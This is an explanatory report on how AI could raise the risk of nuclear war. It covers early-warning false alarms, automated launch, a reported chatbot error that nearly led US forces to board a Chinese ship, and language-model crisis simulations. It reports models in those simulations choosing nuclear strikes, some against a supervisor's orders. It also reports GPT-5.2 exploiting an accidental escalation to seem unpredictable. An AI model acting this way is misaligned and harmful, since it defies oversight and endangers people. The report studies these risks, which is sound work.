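Suppose a country has two independent sensors with the error rates used earlier, and accepts an alarm only if both report an attack on the same day. Both would give a false alarm on only one day in a million, so even in peacetime about 91 percent of joint alarms would be real. If both sensors sent their data through one program that falsely reported a joint attack on one day in 10,000, that share would fall to about 9 percent, and most of the benefit of the second sensor would be lost.

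Combining data is still useful, since a person watching two screens might miss a connection that software would find. But officers would need a separate way to see what each sensor had reported. After 1980, the American military adopted a version of this rule by telling its bomber command to wait for NORAD's confidence assessment or for data directly from the sensors before changing its alert posture.

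Horowitz expects people to overrate a new AI system at first, which makes them less likely to look for errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little, even if it has improved. Ideally, their trust would eventually match its performance, but this is hard to achieve in early warning because most officers will never see a real attack and will rarely see a serious false alarm.

Horowitz also points out that armed forces want their systems to work, which is a good reason to doubt the worst predictions. The American military has been slow to adopt AI for critical tasks partly because it has trouble proving that the software is reliable. This caution should keep out obviously bad systems, but perhaps not one that performs well for ten years and then fails in its first real crisis.

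### Does short warning lead to automatic launch?

If missiles arrive too quickly for leaders to respond, a government might let a computer respond for them. Lowther and McGiffin made this argument in 2019 for an American system of automated retaliation and have since repeated it. Their critics worried mainly about an accidental launch, according to *Strangelove redux* (2019) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

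Nuclear powers have faced very short warning times for decades, because a submarine close to an enemy's coast can hit targets within minutes. The United States still left the launch decision to people. It automated the delivery of the order, so that it reaches the forces quickly once a person has activated the system. It also relied on missile submarines and flying command posts that an enemy would struggle to destroy in a single attack.

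The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. In the Bulletin's account, three officers would then fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on how the system worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

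Perimeter is often cited in warnings about automated launch, but it also shows how a country can avoid firing on warning. A false radar track alone could not have set it off. A Soviet leader facing an uncertain alarm could have activated Perimeter and waited, knowing that retaliation was still possible if the attack was real. The system was still dangerous. For example, if a nuclear accident had happened during a communications failure, a few officers might have had to decide whether to destroy another country.

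Horowitz thinks that a government's confidence in its ability to retaliate will influence its decisions about automation more than the technology will. The more confident it is, the less likely it should be to automate in dangerous ways. By that reasoning, a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, has more reason to automate than the United States does. Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence to test the theory. China doesn't fit it neatly, because it is moving towards launch on warning even as its arsenal grows. But a person can still make the final decision under launch on warning, which makes it different from automated launch.

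### The value of being able to wait

After an alarm, a government can fire at once, wait for the first nuclear explosions, or ride out the whole attack before retaliating. According to Hays, the United States keeps its choice ambiguous to discourage enemies from planning around it.

A simple calculation shows why survivable forces make waiting easier. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* what the country would lose by waiting if the attack was real. Firing at once makes sense only if

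p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a mistaken war would be 100 times as bad as losing the missiles in silos, *p*, the chance that the alarm is real, would have to exceed 99 percent to justify a launch. A country with submarines safely at sea might be in this position, and a crisis alarm with a 91 percent chance of being real would not be enough. If a country could lose nearly all its nuclear weapons by waiting, its leaders might consider a mistaken war only five times as bad as waiting too long. The threshold would then fall to 83 percent, which the same alarm would exceed.

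This comparison probably makes launching look better than it is, because firing back does not stop the warheads already on their way. It may destroy some weapons the enemy has held back, but mostly it preserves a retaliation that was meant mainly to deter the attack.

Better warning could also increase the danger. By the same calculation, if AI cut false alarms tenfold, an alarm during a crisis would be real about 99 percent of the time. That might persuade a government that had always planned to wait that it could safely fire at once. Its chance of launching because of a false alarm alone during a 30-day crisis would then be about 0.3 percent, compared with zero under the older system and a firm policy of waiting.

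AI could also make waiting harder if it can find mobile missiles, or if governments fear that it can. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares the methods for tracking these missiles to those of car insurers, which can use a phone app to learn a driver's habits and recognise who is driving.

Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines might stay out for months and give a small nuclear power a more reliable way to retaliate. But nobody on board could question a mistaken order or deal with an accident. The US Air Force rejected uncrewed nuclear missions for its B-21 bomber, while Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

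### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation, because the leader has a strong reason to back down. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a computer could make such a threat more credible because it would launch regardless of the consequences. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

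Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

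| Participants | Effect on belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12 percentage points | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant change | Down 9 percentage points |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The result was weaker in the second experiment, possibly because its milder wording omitted that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

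Members of Parliament (MPs), who have more influence over policy than the other respondents, put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge. Another possible explanation is that backing down would have been easier to justify to voters in that case.

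This is some evidence that automation could make threats more effective, but it is less consistent than a later article by the same researchers suggests. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), written for a wider audience, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, without separating the three groups. The researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble confirming this, and might suspect that someone in Moscow could still switch the system off.

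The threat would also carry a large risk for Russia. If its warning system gave a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days, an automatic launcher would have about a 3 percent chance of firing by mistake during a 30-day crisis. If wartime conditions raised the rate to 1 percent of days, the chance would be about 26 percent. Participants in the first experiment also thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with automation. That fear might help Russia intimidate NATO, but Russia would also suffer the retaliation for an accidental launch. A Russian leader would therefore have good reason to claim that the system was on while keeping it off.

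## What happens when AI shapes intelligence and advice in a crisis?

Most military AI has no connection to nuclear weapons or missile warning, but it can still affect the risk of nuclear war by influencing conventional decisions that start or widen a war. A false report can send forces after the wrong target, and a poor list of options can leave out the choice that would have calmed a crisis. In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

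### From a report to a decision

SIPRI's 2025 paper divides military decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, for example by marking every ship in the Persian Gulf on a map. Predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do about it.

Even an AI system that only describes a situation can make a commander more likely to escalate, because the layout and wording of its output affect how people interpret it. A commander would probably respond very differently to "ship carrying nuclear components" than to "one document may refer to nuclear components", even though both could describe the same evidence.

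A prescriptive system can do harm by offering too few options. Suppose a commander asks for ways to stop a ship, and the software suggests disabling its engine, landing troops on it by helicopter or blocking its path with a destroyer. The commander chooses the destroyer because it seems moderate, though all three options risk a fight. Nobody considers contacting the ship's owner or the Chinese government, because engineers built the software to match forces to targets, like the software in the JADC2 test.

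SIPRI argues that the main danger is software weakening the conditions people need to exercise judgement, rather than replacing the people themselves. An officer may be unable to see how a program reached its answer, or may understand the program but have no time to check the data. It is also easy to overestimate what software can do when it converses fluently.

The consequences of a mistake depend partly on how a country controls its nuclear weapons. Storing warheads away from launchers, as India and China usually do in peacetime, gives leaders more time to discover an error. China may also require a group to approve a nuclear strike, whereas an American president can order one alone. A group might notice a mistake that one person would miss, but this is less likely if they all read the same AI-written summary.

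### The Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the military's usual format for intelligence reports. American forces began preparing to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials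 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers would know to check a chatbot's answer on a screen, but once the same claim appears in the usual format, they may assume that an analyst has already checked it. The subject of the report probably added to the problem, since a shipment of nuclear components seems to require quick action.

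Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence instead of relying on the finished report. Schuler doesn't say what prompted them to check. The episode is fairly reassuring if military rules required it, but much less so if one officer happened to be suspicious.

The story relies on four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not specify where it was going. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and no official account appears to have followed.

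The claim that the report almost started a war is hard to assess. If American troops had boarded the ship, China might have protested, sent warships to escort its merchant vessels or seized an American ship in return. A war would have required more decisions by both governments, and nuclear use would have required further escalation, such as American strikes on Chinese missile brigades. There is no public report that either country changed the alert level of its nuclear forces. The incident is evidence that a chatbot's mistake can set off a military operation against a nuclear power's ship, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

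Intelligence agencies can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The dispute angered China but did not lead to fighting, and its slow pace gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection. AI could make such errors more dangerous by shortening the time between a suspicion and an operation.

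The Pentagon wants to use AI much more widely. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with decision support for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon's own principles require its AI to be reliable and traceable. But Schuler reports that CNN found military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Officials have warned that mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

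### How well do people check a machine?

The analyst's apparent failure to catch the chatbot's mistake looks like automation bias, although one case cannot show how common the problem is. SIPRI, citing a study of the Patriot air-defence system, points out that armed forces have long used automated systems that can encourage this bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified each aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crews did not correct it in time.

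*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

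If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make them too trusting. Officers and intelligence analysts might do better than the public, because they are trained to weigh evidence and have more to lose from a mistake. But they also work under time pressure, and their superiors may want them to use the software. Public experiments on serving personnel are scarce, so it is hard to say how often they would accept a false report.

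More reports can mean more uncaught errors, even if AI is as accurate as a human analyst. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a week, 2 percent of the reports contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 90 percent of those errors. One bad report would get through about every five weeks. If AI let the analysts produce 1,000 reports a week with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers caught only half the errors, ten bad reports would get through every week. Even if AI cut the error rate to 0.5 percent, two or three a week would still get through.

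### Early crisis simulations

Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the other, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different choices when the researchers altered the scenario.

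Neither Rivera's study nor Lamparth's game tested whether models are more ready than humans to use nuclear weapons, because Rivera's study had no human participants and Lamparth's game had no nuclear options. People sometimes combine the two results to make that claim. SIPRI comes close to this when it cites Rivera's study for the finding that models chose more escalatory options than human participants.

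A 2025 experiment on 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, also produced nuclear strikes, some of them against a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were not safer, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

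On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that Payne ranked from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their rankings. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a side won if its lead became large enough.

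Payne also included accidents in the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, including a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

Ninety-five percent of games crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets), and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic attack (one on major cities).

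| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it launched all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, all through accidents |

The figures for tactical use may be too high. Payne counts every choice ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher-ranked options are only threats of a larger attack. Some of the games he counts may therefore have involved no nuclear explosion. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme choice more severe.

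None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice they made, returning forces to their original positions, accounted for about 7 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

The accidental escalations could be misread as deliberate. A model could have used its public statement to explain the accident, but Payne describes several cases in which a model tried to benefit from the misunderstanding instead. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its accident might lead Claude to think GPT-5.2 was willing to "escalate unpredictably".

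### Did the rules produce the result?

Payne's scoring system explains some of the aggression. Territory moved towards the side that escalated further, so a cautious model would steadily lose it to an aggressive one. Threats to destroy cities also counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. A model could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as its opponent did not do the same on that turn. In a real war, the victim could still retaliate with its surviving submarines and missiles.

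The instructions also encouraged nuclear use, so a model that used nuclear weapons in these games was partly doing what the prompt suggested. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the instructions mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that all options had to be considered when the nation faced destruction.

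GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one about striking first, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

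Payne considers the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but this comparison is between models in a game and leaders in the real world. No humans played Payne's game, and they might also have used nuclear weapons freely, knowing that no one could die. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings with confidence.

### What models recommend when asked once

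In a very different test, models chose nuclear use far less often. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend what a country should do in a crisis. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and the researchers used real nuclear powers as the country making the decision. The models chose from five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, listed in a random order each time. They gave about 380,000 answers across escalation and three other topics, such as arms control.

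The share of escalation answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but only 1.9 percent of the time. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58 percent of its answers.

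Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest probably comes from Payne's scoring, the prompts and how each side reacted to the other.

The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the prompts. A commander who asked once could receive a recommendation that the same model would not repeat a minute later, and would have no way to tell. Engineers can reduce this variation by changing a setting, but the more consistent answers could still be wrong.

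### Small changes in the question

The models' advice also depends on which country is asking. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country asking was North Korea. This might be sound reasoning, because North Korea has weaker conventional forces than its main enemies, or it might be a stereotype that the models learned from their training data. Jensen and colleagues say their experiment cannot show which explanation is right. If American officers used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour, a stereotype could lead them to see a nuclear threat in an ambiguous move.

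The researchers also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. A frightened official might well write such sentences in a real crisis.

The language of a question can change an AI model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of a dispute between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for the next move. They varied only the language, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

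That experiment also showed a problem with using games to predict what advice AI models would give. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An officer who asked a commercial chatbot for nuclear advice might therefore get a refusal, although a military could use a version that refuses less or describe the question as an exercise.

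Models in real use would also have different instructions from those in the games, access to intelligence, and human advisers who could disagree with them. Nobody has shown that a model's rate of nuclear use in a game predicts what it would recommend in those conditions, and companies replace models so quickly that any measured rate is soon out of date. There is better evidence that a model's advice can change with the wording of the prompt, the country involved, or when the same question is asked again. This is a serious weakness in a crisis adviser even if it never mentions nuclear weapons, because its advice on whether to follow a ship or board it could change just as easily.

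### Using AI to test assumptions

The same models could help leaders avoid escalation. Payne argues that they could play thousands of simulated crises, far more than human players have time for, and so help planners look for weaknesses in an alliance or a deterrent threat. Before attacking a radar, planners could also ask a model how the radar's owner might interpret the strike. Even if the model predicted the reaction wrongly, its answer might still be useful if it mentioned something the planners had overlooked, such as that the radar also watches for nuclear missiles.

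Payne's games offer some evidence that models can do this. In the scenario about striking first, Claude identified that each side might be mistaking the other's "defensive preparations" for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. This kind of misunderstanding leads to inadvertent escalation. But in another game Claude identified a dangerous spiral and made a massive nuclear escalation anyway, so a model may be more useful for explaining a danger than for recommending a response.

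SIPRI makes a related distinction between puzzles, which AI can solve by putting data together, and mysteries, such as another government's intentions, which it handles badly. Later evidence doesn't fit this distinction neatly. The chatbot got the contents of a ship's hold wrong, although that was a puzzle, and Payne's models were often good at predicting each other's intentions. On a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time.

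The models' forecasts were worst when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, yet predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Human analysts also fail to foresee surprise attacks, and Payne did not compare the models with people. But if a program is right for weeks, its users could come to trust it just before its most serious mistake.

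Asking for disagreement might reduce that risk. An analyst testing the report about the Chinese ship could have asked a separate model to list innocent explanations for the cargo, along with the documents that would rule them out. This would work best if the analyst then checked the original documents, because two models with similar training could make the same error.

Payne says that simulations will be reliable only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. They can do this for trade disputes or border clashes, which have happened many times, but there has never been a nuclear war between major powers to calibrate against. Planners can therefore use simulations to discover ways a crisis might escalate, but not to learn how likely each one is.

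## What could keep conventional and nuclear operations apart?

Klare and Bugos both doubted that one treaty could cover all the technologies that worried them. The dangers also differ, so a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, advance notice of a launch can suggest that a missile is conventional, but it won't help a country that has just lost a warning radar.

| Danger | Remedy | Who would have to agree | How others could check | Military advantage lost |
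| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead ambiguity | Notice of launches | The attacker alone, or both sides by treaty | Compare notices with detected launches | Surprise |
| Warhead ambiguity | Separate bases for nuclear and conventional missiles | Each owner alone | Satellites, or inspectors with radiation detectors | Flexibility, and an enemy's hesitation to attack |
| Entanglement | A pledge not to attack nuclear command | The United States, Russia and China | Only after an attack | Freedom to hit shared radars and satellites |
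| Errors by AI | Human control and testing rules | Each country alone, or jointly | Almost impossible from outside | Some speed |
| Short warning | Limits on missile numbers or locations | Every country with such missiles in a region | Satellites and inspections on land, with more difficulty at sea and in the air | Fast strikes on defended or moving targets |

### From expert talks to treaties

Klare arranged his proposals from the easiest to the hardest. He wanted Congress to hold hearings on the dangers, and scientists from rival countries to meet informally while their governments had little contact. Pugwash, an organisation that has arranged such meetings since the Cold War, brought several dozen experts to Geneva in December 2019 to discuss hypersonic weapons. Later meetings could include former officials, who might carry ideas back to their governments. Official talks would follow,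 then joint statements, and finally binding treaties.

Klare's priorities for those treaties were a ban on attacking another country's nuclear command, by missile or computer, and measures to stop drone swarms from attacking missile submarines and mobile launchers. He also wanted strict limits on software that informs or starts major battlefield decisions. Those limits could cover most of the command software the Pentagon now buys, including programs with no link to nuclear weapons.

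Bugos sorted similar ideas by how long they would take. Hotlines, agreed definitions, codes of conduct, unilateral promises and information exchanges seemed possible within five years, while formal agreements might take ten or more. Participants in the project's workshops wanted better hotlines for every technology they discussed, although a hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. Some doubted that countries would follow codes of conduct in a war.

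Governments have acted on few of these ideas, and some of the steps they did take came before the reports:

| Proposal | What had happened by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Resume US–Russia talks on strategic stability | The talks had not resumed |
| Begin similar US–China talks | The two governments met once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023 |
| Promise that humans will decide on nuclear use | Britain, France and the United States promised this in 2022, and China in 2024 |
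| Review the safeguards on nuclear weapons | The United States announced a review in 2022 |
| Ban cyberattacks on nuclear command | No agreement |
| Replace New START and include intercontinental gliders | The treaty expired without a replacement |

The American and Russian talks came closest to addressing hypersonic missiles. In September 2021 the two governments agreed to set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The group had not met by the time Russia invaded Ukraine five months later and Washington suspended the talks. China declined to follow up the 2023 meeting because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026, but to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

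Bugos hoped that one country's promise would encourage others to make the same one. This has worked to some extent in space. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and seven other countries had followed by the time of Bugos's report. That December more than 150 countries backed the idea in a UN vote. But the eight did not include Russia, China or India, the other countries that had destroyed satellites in tests.

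### Announcing a launch

Several agreements already require countries to announce some missile launches. Negotiators wrote most of them with ballistic missile tests in mind, so they cover few hypersonic weapons:

| Agreement | Launches that require notice | Hypersonic missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States–Soviet Union, 1971 | Planned missile launches beyond national territory towards the other country | The wording could include them, but only on those flights |
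| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | Long-range ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines | Probably only gliders on such missiles, such as Avangard |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Excludes cruise missiles and is unclear on gliders |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea | Excludes cruise missiles such as BrahMos |
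| China–Russia, 2009 | Some ballistic missiles and space rockets | Unclear for gliders |

The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. It does not depend on New START, so it remained in force after that treaty expired. The voluntary Hague Code had 143 members by Bugos's count, but China was not one of them. The United States and China have no comparable agreement with each other, though they would be the main opponents in a war over Taiwan.

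A new agreement could list gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles by name. Each side could check compliance fairly easily for gliders, because satellites would detect their rockets and it could compare those launches with the notices it had received. Bugos suggested that China set up a nuclear risk reduction centre and connect it to the American and Russian ones, which exchange such messages around the clock.

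Giving notice of missile tests would have almost no downside. In a war, an attacker would lose surprise by giving notice, though Russia still notified Washington before firing Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine. A habit of giving notice could also make a launch without notice more alarming than if the attacker had never given notice at all. Suppose a defender puts the chance that a missile is nuclear at 10 percent, and thinks the attacker would announce 90 percent of its conventional launches but only 1 percent of its nuclear ones. By Bayes' rule, notice would lower the chance that the missile is nuclear to about 0.1 percent, while silence would raise it to about 52 percent.

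### Separating the missiles

Klare also suggested that countries find a way to signal that a hypersonic missile has a conventional warhead, but did not say how they could do this. Bugos proposed that American and Russian officers tell each other which of their hypersonic weapons are nuclear, which are conventional and which can be either. They could also send observers to each other's missile exercises.

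A list would be more credible if inspectors could check it. New START offered a model. When a country declared that an object on a missile was not nuclear, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm it. This check works at a base, but not once the missile is in flight.

Suppose a country declares that a brigade's 24 launchers are all conventional, but three secretly carry nuclear warheads. If inspectors choose five at random, the chance that they find at least one is

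1 − (19 × 18 × 17) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.52

or about 52 percent. With ten launchers, it would be about 82 percent. Even a small number of inspections could therefore discourage cheating, but they would only show what the missiles carried that day. Crews could change the warheads after the inspectors left, and no country would admit inspectors during a war.

Separate bases would make cheating harder, especially if the conventional ones had no bunkers suitable for nuclear warheads. Any country could do this alone. The United States would give up very little, since all its hypersonic missiles are conventional. China would have to assign each DF-26 unit only one kind of warhead and station the conventional and nuclear units far enough apart that they would not mix in a war. American commanders might then attack the conventional units with less hesitation, which makes China less likely to accept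 the idea, even though separation would help most there.

### Leaving nuclear command alone

A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would do little to reduce entanglement unless it also covered equipment with conventional uses. Each side would then have to spare equipment that was helping its enemy fight. The United States could not destroy a Russian warning radar that was helping Russia to target American satellites, and China could not attack the American warning satellites that alert missile defences in the Pacific.

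Governments would also need to agree on what the pledge protects. If they exchanged lists, a country might add ordinary air-defence radars to save them from attack. If they kept the lists secret, an attacker could break the pledge without knowing it. India and Pakistan have a narrower agreement. Each January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear facilities they promise not to attack, but these are places such as reactors and fuel plants, not command posts.

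Klare thought a joint statement against cyberattacks on nuclear command would be a useful start. He quotes Acton, who said other countries could not verify such a promise in the usual way but called it "enforceable", because each could detect an intrusion and retaliate. However, a government might not discover the intrusion for years, and retaliating against the other side's nuclear command would create the danger the promise was meant to prevent.

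Spying makes the problem harder because, as Bugos notes, finding an intruder in a computer reveals little about what the intruder intends. Code that copies files could later let someone disable the system. An effective ban might therefore also have to cover espionage, and intelligence agencies would object strongly. Acton's more modest proposal, which Klare supports, is for each government to create internal barriers to operations that might accidentally reach nuclear systems. For example, a president could insist on personally approving them.

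Bugos wanted countries to separate some of their own conventional and nuclear equipment, which they could do without an agreement. The United States could build a basic communications system used only for nuclear retaliation. An enemy could then attack conventional links without cutting the president off from nuclear forces. The system would be expensive, and it might make conventional satellites more tempting targets, because attacking them would seem safer.

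If prevention fails, governments can at least contact each other quickly. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war.

### Limiting missiles

The best precedent for limits on fast missiles is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which removed the Pershing missiles that had frightened Soviet leaders. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to work out which kind of warhead a missile carried. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. China was never a party to it, and most of China's missiles fall within the banned range.

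Limits on location would be less drastic. Governments could follow Sanchez's advice and keep hypersonic missiles out of range of rival capitals. Dark Eagle, which can fly a little over 2,700 kilometres, could reach Beijing from Tokyo, about 2,100 kilometres away, but not from Guam, about 4,000 kilometres away. But Guam is also about 2,750 kilometres from Taiwan. If the Army could base Dark Eagle no closer than Guam, the missile would be nearly useless in a war over Taiwan, which is what the United States most wants it for.

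Satellites could watch for large launchers on land, and inspectors could visit their bases. Ships and bombers are much harder to restrict because they can move within range in hours or days. An agreement covering only land-based missiles would leave out ARRW and Tsirkon and might encourage countries to put more missiles at sea.

Bugos proposed that whatever treaty followed New START should limit ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range, both nuclear and conventional. The limit would do little about short warning, since these gliders reach their targets no sooner than a ballistic missile. The better argument for it is that accurate conventional gliders could destroy missile silos, as Sanchez found, and a low limit would leave a country too few gliders to threaten a rival's whole force.

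New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It counted Avangard because an ICBM carries it. It also barred each country from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

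New START expired on 5 February 2026. Croucher noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. The expiry matters mainly because each side now has less reliable information about the other's nuclear forces, so a government may be quicker to believe that its rival could disarm it. It did not directly make a conventional missile harder to identify, because the treaty never covered Dark Eagle, Kinzhal or the DF-17.

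Bugos also suggested that workshop ideas about drones could become rules, such as keeping them away from missile silos, mobile launchers and the likely patrol areas of submarines. A country could complain about a drone it saw over its silos, but complaining about one near a submarine would reveal roughly where the submarine was.

### Promises of human control

Governments have made the most progress on the promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made that promise jointly in 2022. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China and the United States had said so together. Their statement was not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

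US law includes a similar policy. In July 2024 the Arms Control Association urged the Senate to support an amendment by Senator Ed Markey that would make it US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for all decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Association's *Emerging Technology* page. The defence act that became law that December made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The policy sets no technical standard for software.

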